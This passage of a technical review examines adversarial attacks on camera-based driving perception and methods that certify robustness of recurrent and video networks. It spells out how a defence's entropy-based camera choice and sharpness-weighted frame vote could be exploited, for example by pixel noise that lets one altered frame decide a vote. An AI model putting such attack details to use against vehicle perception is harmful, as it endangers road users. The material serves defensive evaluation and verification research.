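The adapted gradient attack reduced the relative benefit from 51% to 37%. The article's conclusion wrongly links the 18.2% to adaptive attacks, for which the lowest figure is 23.7%. Even 26.4% may be too favourable. The adapted gradient attack averages gradients over the image filtering and the rescaled probabilities. Averaging is a technique for defences that involve randomness, but neither step is random. Rounding colours blocks the gradient, so an attacker needs to approximate the rounding step with a function that lets the gradient through.

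The defence has other weaknesses. It uses whichever camera is more certain, even when the cameras disagree. If the clean camera gives a stop sign a probability of 70% and the altered camera gives a speed limit sign 95%, the defence uses the altered view because its entropy, the measure of uncertainty, is lower. Dividing all the scores by 3 also leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged.

The vote has a similar weakness because it gives more weight to frames that look sharp. It measures sharpness by the variance of the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours, so pixel-level noise raises this value. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers every grey value by 8, the variance rises by about 8² × (4² + 4) = 1,280. If clean frames have a variance of 400, the altered frame would have 1,680, more than four clean frames combined. One altered frame could decide a five-frame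 vote if the other weighting factors were equal. An optimized perturbation would not be fully random, so the effect might be smaller, but the adaptive tests should include an attacker who exploits it.

The 2025 preprint of the same study describes defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's probabilities, and sequences of at least 15 seconds. The 2026 article instead describes one-second clips and rescaled probabilities, without distillation. Both versions report the same precision of 79.8 and failure rate of 18.2%, so it is unclear which setup produced these numbers.

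Requiring two cameras to agree would help most against an attacker who can edit only one stream. If attacks on the two streams succeeded independently, each half the time, both would succeed a quarter of the time. But a printed board or altered sign appears to both cameras, so their errors would often coincide. In 45 of the 500 sequences in the full dataset, the two views are crops from one camera, which makes them even less independent.

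LiDAR and cameras fail in less similar ways than two cameras do, so comparing LiDAR with camera data could reveal some attacks that affect both cameras. This comparison might also have exposed the old LiDAR sweeps in the DejaVu simulation. But with only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. If the vehicle brakes whenever they disagree, an attacker can stop it by disturbing either one.

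Voting across frames delays reaction by 167 to 233 milliseconds, according to Joshi and colleagues, and at 100 km/h a car travels 6.5 metres in the longer of these times. In one passage they attribute 12% of the detection errors on highways to this delay, and in another 24%. Extending the window from 7 to 30 frames would lower the failure rate only from 18.2% to 17.6%, but would raise the delay to one second.

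## Proofs that a model withstands a limited number of altered frames

A defence that survives an attack may still fail against a better one. A certified guarantee removes this doubt for a given clip by proving that no perturbation within stated limits changes the output. If an attack succeeds with a budget of 0.25 and a proof holds for a budget of 0.02, the smallest perturbation that fools the model is larger than 0.02 and no larger than 0.25, but its exact size is unknown. A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists, since the proof method may be too imprecise.

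### Enclosing the hidden states

The usual method for a recurrent network is bound propagation. The verifier computes a region that contains every hidden state the attacker could cause at one frame, applies the network's update to get a region for the next frame, and repeats this until it reaches the output. The proof is complete if every output in the final region has the correct label.

In the earlier five-frame example, hₜ = 0.8 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, the clean state is 1.0 and the label is the sign of h₅. If the attacker can change only frame 3, by up to 0.6, then h₃ lies between 0.4 and 1.6, h₄ between 0.52 and 1.48, and h₅ between 0.616 and 1.384. Every possible value of h₅ is positive, so no allowed change to frame 3 can flip the label. If the attacker can change all five inputs by up to 0.6 each, h₅ can lie anywhere from −1.02 to 3.02, and the proof correctly fails because some allowed changes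 flip the label.

The intervals are exact here because the state is a single number. When the state has several entries, giving each its own interval ignores how they vary together. For example, a network might rotate a two-entry state by 45 degrees at every step. A square of possible states keeps its size and returns to its starting position after eight steps. But the separate intervals form an upright box around the rotated square that is √2 times as wide, and the next step starts from that larger box. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although no real state has moved further from the clean one.

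Ko and colleagues reduce this loss in POPQORN by bounding each class score with linear functions of the input frames. They replace each nonlinear function with a line above it and a line below it, or with planes where an LSTM multiplies two varying quantities. Working back from the output to the inputs gives

score ≥ Σₜ Aₜ · xₜ + b,

where the vectors Aₜ and the number b come from the weights and the bounding lines. If the attacker can change every value in a set S of frames by up to ε, the right-hand side can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in Aₜ, added up over the frames in S. The guarantee holds if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. The bounding lines themselves depend on ε, so the method finds the largest provable budget by trial, halving the search range each time.

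Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on handwritten digits, cutting each 784-pixel image into strips that served as frames. The table shows average budgets for LSTMs with 32 hidden units when every frame may change.

| Frames | Largest budget proved safe | Budget at which an attack succeeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

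With more frames, the largest perturbation the proof covered halved, but the attack needed a slightly larger perturbation to succeed. The longer networks therefore don't seem more fragile, and most of the decline probably comes from bounds that loosen at every step. Computing the bounds for 1,000 images on 16 graphics cards took about four hours with four frames and a day with 14 frames.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes Prover, a faster and tighter method. Prover fits each bounding plane to sampled points, then calculates the largest remaining violation exactly and shifts the plane by that amount so that the bound holds everywhere. It also prepares five candidate planes for each operation and adjusts their mixture by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. For a change to the first of seven frames,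 Prover took 348 seconds per image, or 65 seconds without adjusting the mixture, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

Longer sequences were still harder to certify. With a budget of 0.01 in every frame, Prover certified 91% of correctly classified digits with four frames but only 63% with seven, taking 14.5 and 32.1 seconds per image respectively. It also handled a larger network for motion-sensor data, with four LSTM layers of 256 units each, and networks that recognize spoken words. On a 35-word speech task, it certified 46% of recordings against noise 100 decibels below the signal's peak, which is smaller than one step of a 16-bit recording made at full volume.

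Both methods can also certify one frame at a time, and Ryou and colleagues found that early frames had the smallest provable budgets. They attribute this to approximation errors that build up between an early frame and the output. A small certified budget is therefore weak evidence that a frame is a key frame. In a network whose memory fades, the Jacobian analysis would instead rank the last frame highest.

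One way to avoid the accumulation is to look for an invariant, a condition that the hidden state satisfies at every step. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) use invariants to turn the problem into one about a network without recurrence, and they report that this is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. But according to Ryou and colleagues, the approach covers only plain recurrent networks, not LSTMs.

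### Guarantees through optical flow

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) use real UCF101 clips, which contain motion, unlike the digit strips. Their network combines a convolutional image model with an LSTM. They limit how much the optical flow between neighbouring frames can change, rather than how much each pixel can change. They want to find the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from the clip's flow to the nearest altered flow that changes the label.

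Checking every possible optical flow is impossible, so the method checks points on a grid. This is enough if the network is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant, meaning that its scores change by at most that constant times the change in the input. If the correct class leads by a wide enough margin at a grid point, no input in the surrounding cell can have a different label. The search is a cooperative game in which one player picks a flow field and the other picks which of its entries to change. One algorithm raises the proven lower bound on the radius within which the label cannot change, while a gradient-based attack lowers the upper bound.

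For a clip of a hammer throw, the lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000 iterations, while the nearest successful attack found was at a distance of 5,670.31, about 107 times as far away. For a gymnastics clip, the lower bound was 146.61 and the nearest attack was at 2,100.45. Computing the gradient took around 30 minutes per frame, and updates to the lower bound eventually took hours. The bound rose faster when fewer flow fields could change. This would help in proving robustness to an attack on selected frames, since altering one frame in the middle of a clip changes only two flow fields.

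However, the guarantee is hard to convert into a limit on altered pixels. It covers videos made by applying a changed flow to the original frames, and adding a noise pattern to one frame may not produce such a video. Wu and Kwiatkowska also note that brightening a frame hardly affects the flow, so two clips can have similar flows but quite different pixels. The proof needs a relation between distances in flow and distances in the network's input, which they don't specify because it depends on the method used to compute the flow.

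### Verifying three-dimensional convolutional networks

More recent work deals with convolutional video classifiers. Sasaki, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, introduced VideoStar, which represents a whole set of videos at once. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, include it in a general verification tool under the name VolumeStar, and write the set as

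x = c + Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, subject to Pα ≤ q.

Here c is the clean video, each vᵢ is a video that describes one direction of change, and the inequalities limit the coefficients αᵢ. Convolution maps such a set exactly to another of the same form, so the method tracks how values vary together and avoids the growing boxes of the rotation example. If the attacker can alter only one frame, every vᵢ is zero outside that frame. For clips of 30 colour frames of 32 by 32 pixels, this reduces the number of directions from 92,160 to 3,072. If the attacker could choose any frame, the verifier would have to repeat the proof for each of the 30 positions.

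*Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) reports results for VideoStar on 215 clips of traffic signs. VideoStar certified 91.2% of the clips at a budget of 1/255, 74.9% at 2/255 and 57.2% at 3/255. The average time per clip rose from 222 to 1,044 seconds. Each clip had 16 frames, made by repeating one still image with small shifts, so the classifier had little real motion to process.

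Varghese and colleagues aim for speed. They compute exact bounds for the first convolutional layer, assuming that the attacker makes the same change in several frames, and use looser bounds that are faster to compute for the remaining layers. They tested small networks with two convolutional layers on 30-frame clips of 32 by 32 pixels. One network distinguishes five UCF101 actions, with a clean accuracy of 74.4%. The other sorts Udacity driving clips into three steering classes, with a clean accuracy of 84.2%. The table compares their results with those of CROWN-IBP, an existing bound-propagation method, by the share of all clips certified as correct.

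| Dataset | Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | CROWN-IBP | 0% | 2.1% | 49.9% | 0.27 |
| UCF101 | New method | 7.3% | 18.4% | 48.6% | 0.49 |
| UCF101 | New method, patch only | 12.3% | 19.4% | 61.9% | 0.33 |
| Udacity | CROWN-IBP | 0% | 5.6% | 84.2% | 0.49 |
| Udacity | New method | 0% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 0.21 |
| Udacity | New method, patch only | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.18 |

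If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one unit on the 0–255 scale, so rounding would remove a change that small. Only the first column of results therefore covers perturbations that could survive in an ordinary video file.

On Udacity, the certified share equals the clean accuracy at several budgets, so the method certified every clip that the network classified correctly. This could mean that the network is robust, but a network that almost always answered "straight ahead" would produce the same pattern. Varghese and colleagues do not report how common each steering class is, so the results need a further check.

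A proof that assumes the same change in every frame also excludes attacks that alter only selected frames. For example, suppose a filter detects motion by subtracting one frame from the next. A pattern added to both frames cancels out, but a pattern added to only one changes the filter's output by the full amount. An attacker who can change each frame separately is strictly more powerful than one who must change all frames the same way, because the first can also make any change the second can. One passage in the paper states the reverse. The method can hold chosen frames fixed, but the reported results vary only the budget and the patch size, not the number of altered frames.

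Sampling is faster than proof but gives a weaker result. A sampling version of the method took 0.10 to 0.17 seconds per traffic-sign clip, while VideoStar took minutes. It tests a finite number of points, and Varghese and colleagues state that it gives an estimate, not a certificate. Its reported rate of 99.98% also cannot be a share of 215 clips. Tumlin and colleagues similarly offer a probabilistic mode for networks too large for exact analysis. A guarantee that nearly all randomly drawn perturbations are harmless is useful against sensor noise, but less so against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

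None of these proofs cover the models in recent driving systems. Varghese and colleagues describe the verification of large video transformers and vision-language models as an open problem, partly because sound bounds for attention are missing.

### A guarantee that ignores the size of the change

A simpler guarantee limits only the number of altered frames and lets the attacker replace them entirely. Split the clip into disjoint groups of frames, run the classifier on each group alone, and give each group one vote. Every frame belongs to one group, so altering k frames can change at most k votes. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the label therefore stands whenever

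n₁ − n₂ > 2k.

Suppose a 32-frame clip is divided into 16 groups of two, and the groups vote 12 to 4 for a label. Altering three frames can narrow the vote to 9 to 7, which leaves the label unchanged. Altering four can produce a tie, so the guarantee covers three frames. If the four losing votes were split evenly between two other labels, the lead would be 10 instead of 8, and the guarantee would cover four frames. With a unanimous vote, it would still cover only seven.

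The proof doesn't require access to the weights and works for any classifier, including a transformer. It also applies when only the received clip is available, as is always the case in a vehicle. If that clip has a lead of more than 2k and the attacker altered at most k frames, the clean clip would have received the same label.

The number of clips that qualify depends on how accurate the classifier is with so few frames. As a rough guide, suppose it labels each of the 16 groups correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to one rival label. The correct label then gets at least 12 votes, enough to withstand three altered frames, in 17% of clips if p is 60%, 63% if p is 75% and 98% if p is 90%. The classifier tends to make the same mistakes on groups from the same clip, so real votes would be more lopsided, sometimes towards the right label and sometimes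 towards a wrong one. A useful test on video would report the accuracy on unaltered clips and the distribution of vote leads for several group sizes.

Small groups lose information about motion, because two neighbouring frames may be too close in time to show which way something is moving. No group captures the movement between its last frame and the first frame of the next group. The system can't restore this by carrying a hidden state or a BEV memory across the boundary, because one altered frame could then change many later votes. Overlapping groups would recover some motion, but if every frame belongs to two groups, each altered frame can change two votes, and the lead of 8 votes withstands only one altered frame.

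The guarantee also depends on how frames are grouped. If each group takes every sixteenth frame, it covers the whole clip, but a burst of consecutive altered frames affects many groups. Grouping neighbouring frames into blocks reduces the number affected. In a 128-frame clip with 16 blocks of eight frames, 15 consecutive altered frames, or half a second, touch at most three blocks, which would not change the outcome of a 12–4 vote. However, the clip lasts over four seconds, and a vehicle often has to react sooner.

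### From one output to a vehicle

Each of these guarantees covers one output for one input. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. If a system produced one output per frame and certified 99% of its outputs, 1,080 outputs an hour would still be uncertified, and an attacker might be able to wait for one.

A certificate also shows only that the output is stable, not that it is correct. If the model mistakes a van for empty road in the clean clip, a proof can confirm that it will keep doing so. A proof that an object's class is stable would not rule out tracker hijacking, because the object's position could still change. The verifier would also have to bound the box coordinates, then follow those bounds through the tracker and the planner.

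Many of the physical attacks fall outside the proofs' stated limits. Billboards and delayed streams change many consecutive frames by large amounts, so they exceed both a small ε and a small k. The size of the certified networks is another obstacle, because reducing Udacity's images from 640 pixels wide to 32 to fit them shrinks a car from 60 pixels wide to three.

Verification can partly account for the vehicle's response. Tumlin and colleagues' tool also analyses networks that control a physical system, using equations for how that system moves. This suits a controller that reads a few numbers, such as distance and speed. Verifying a controller that reads camera images would also require a mathematical description of what the camera records from every position the vehicle might reach, including how one wrong output changes the next frame.
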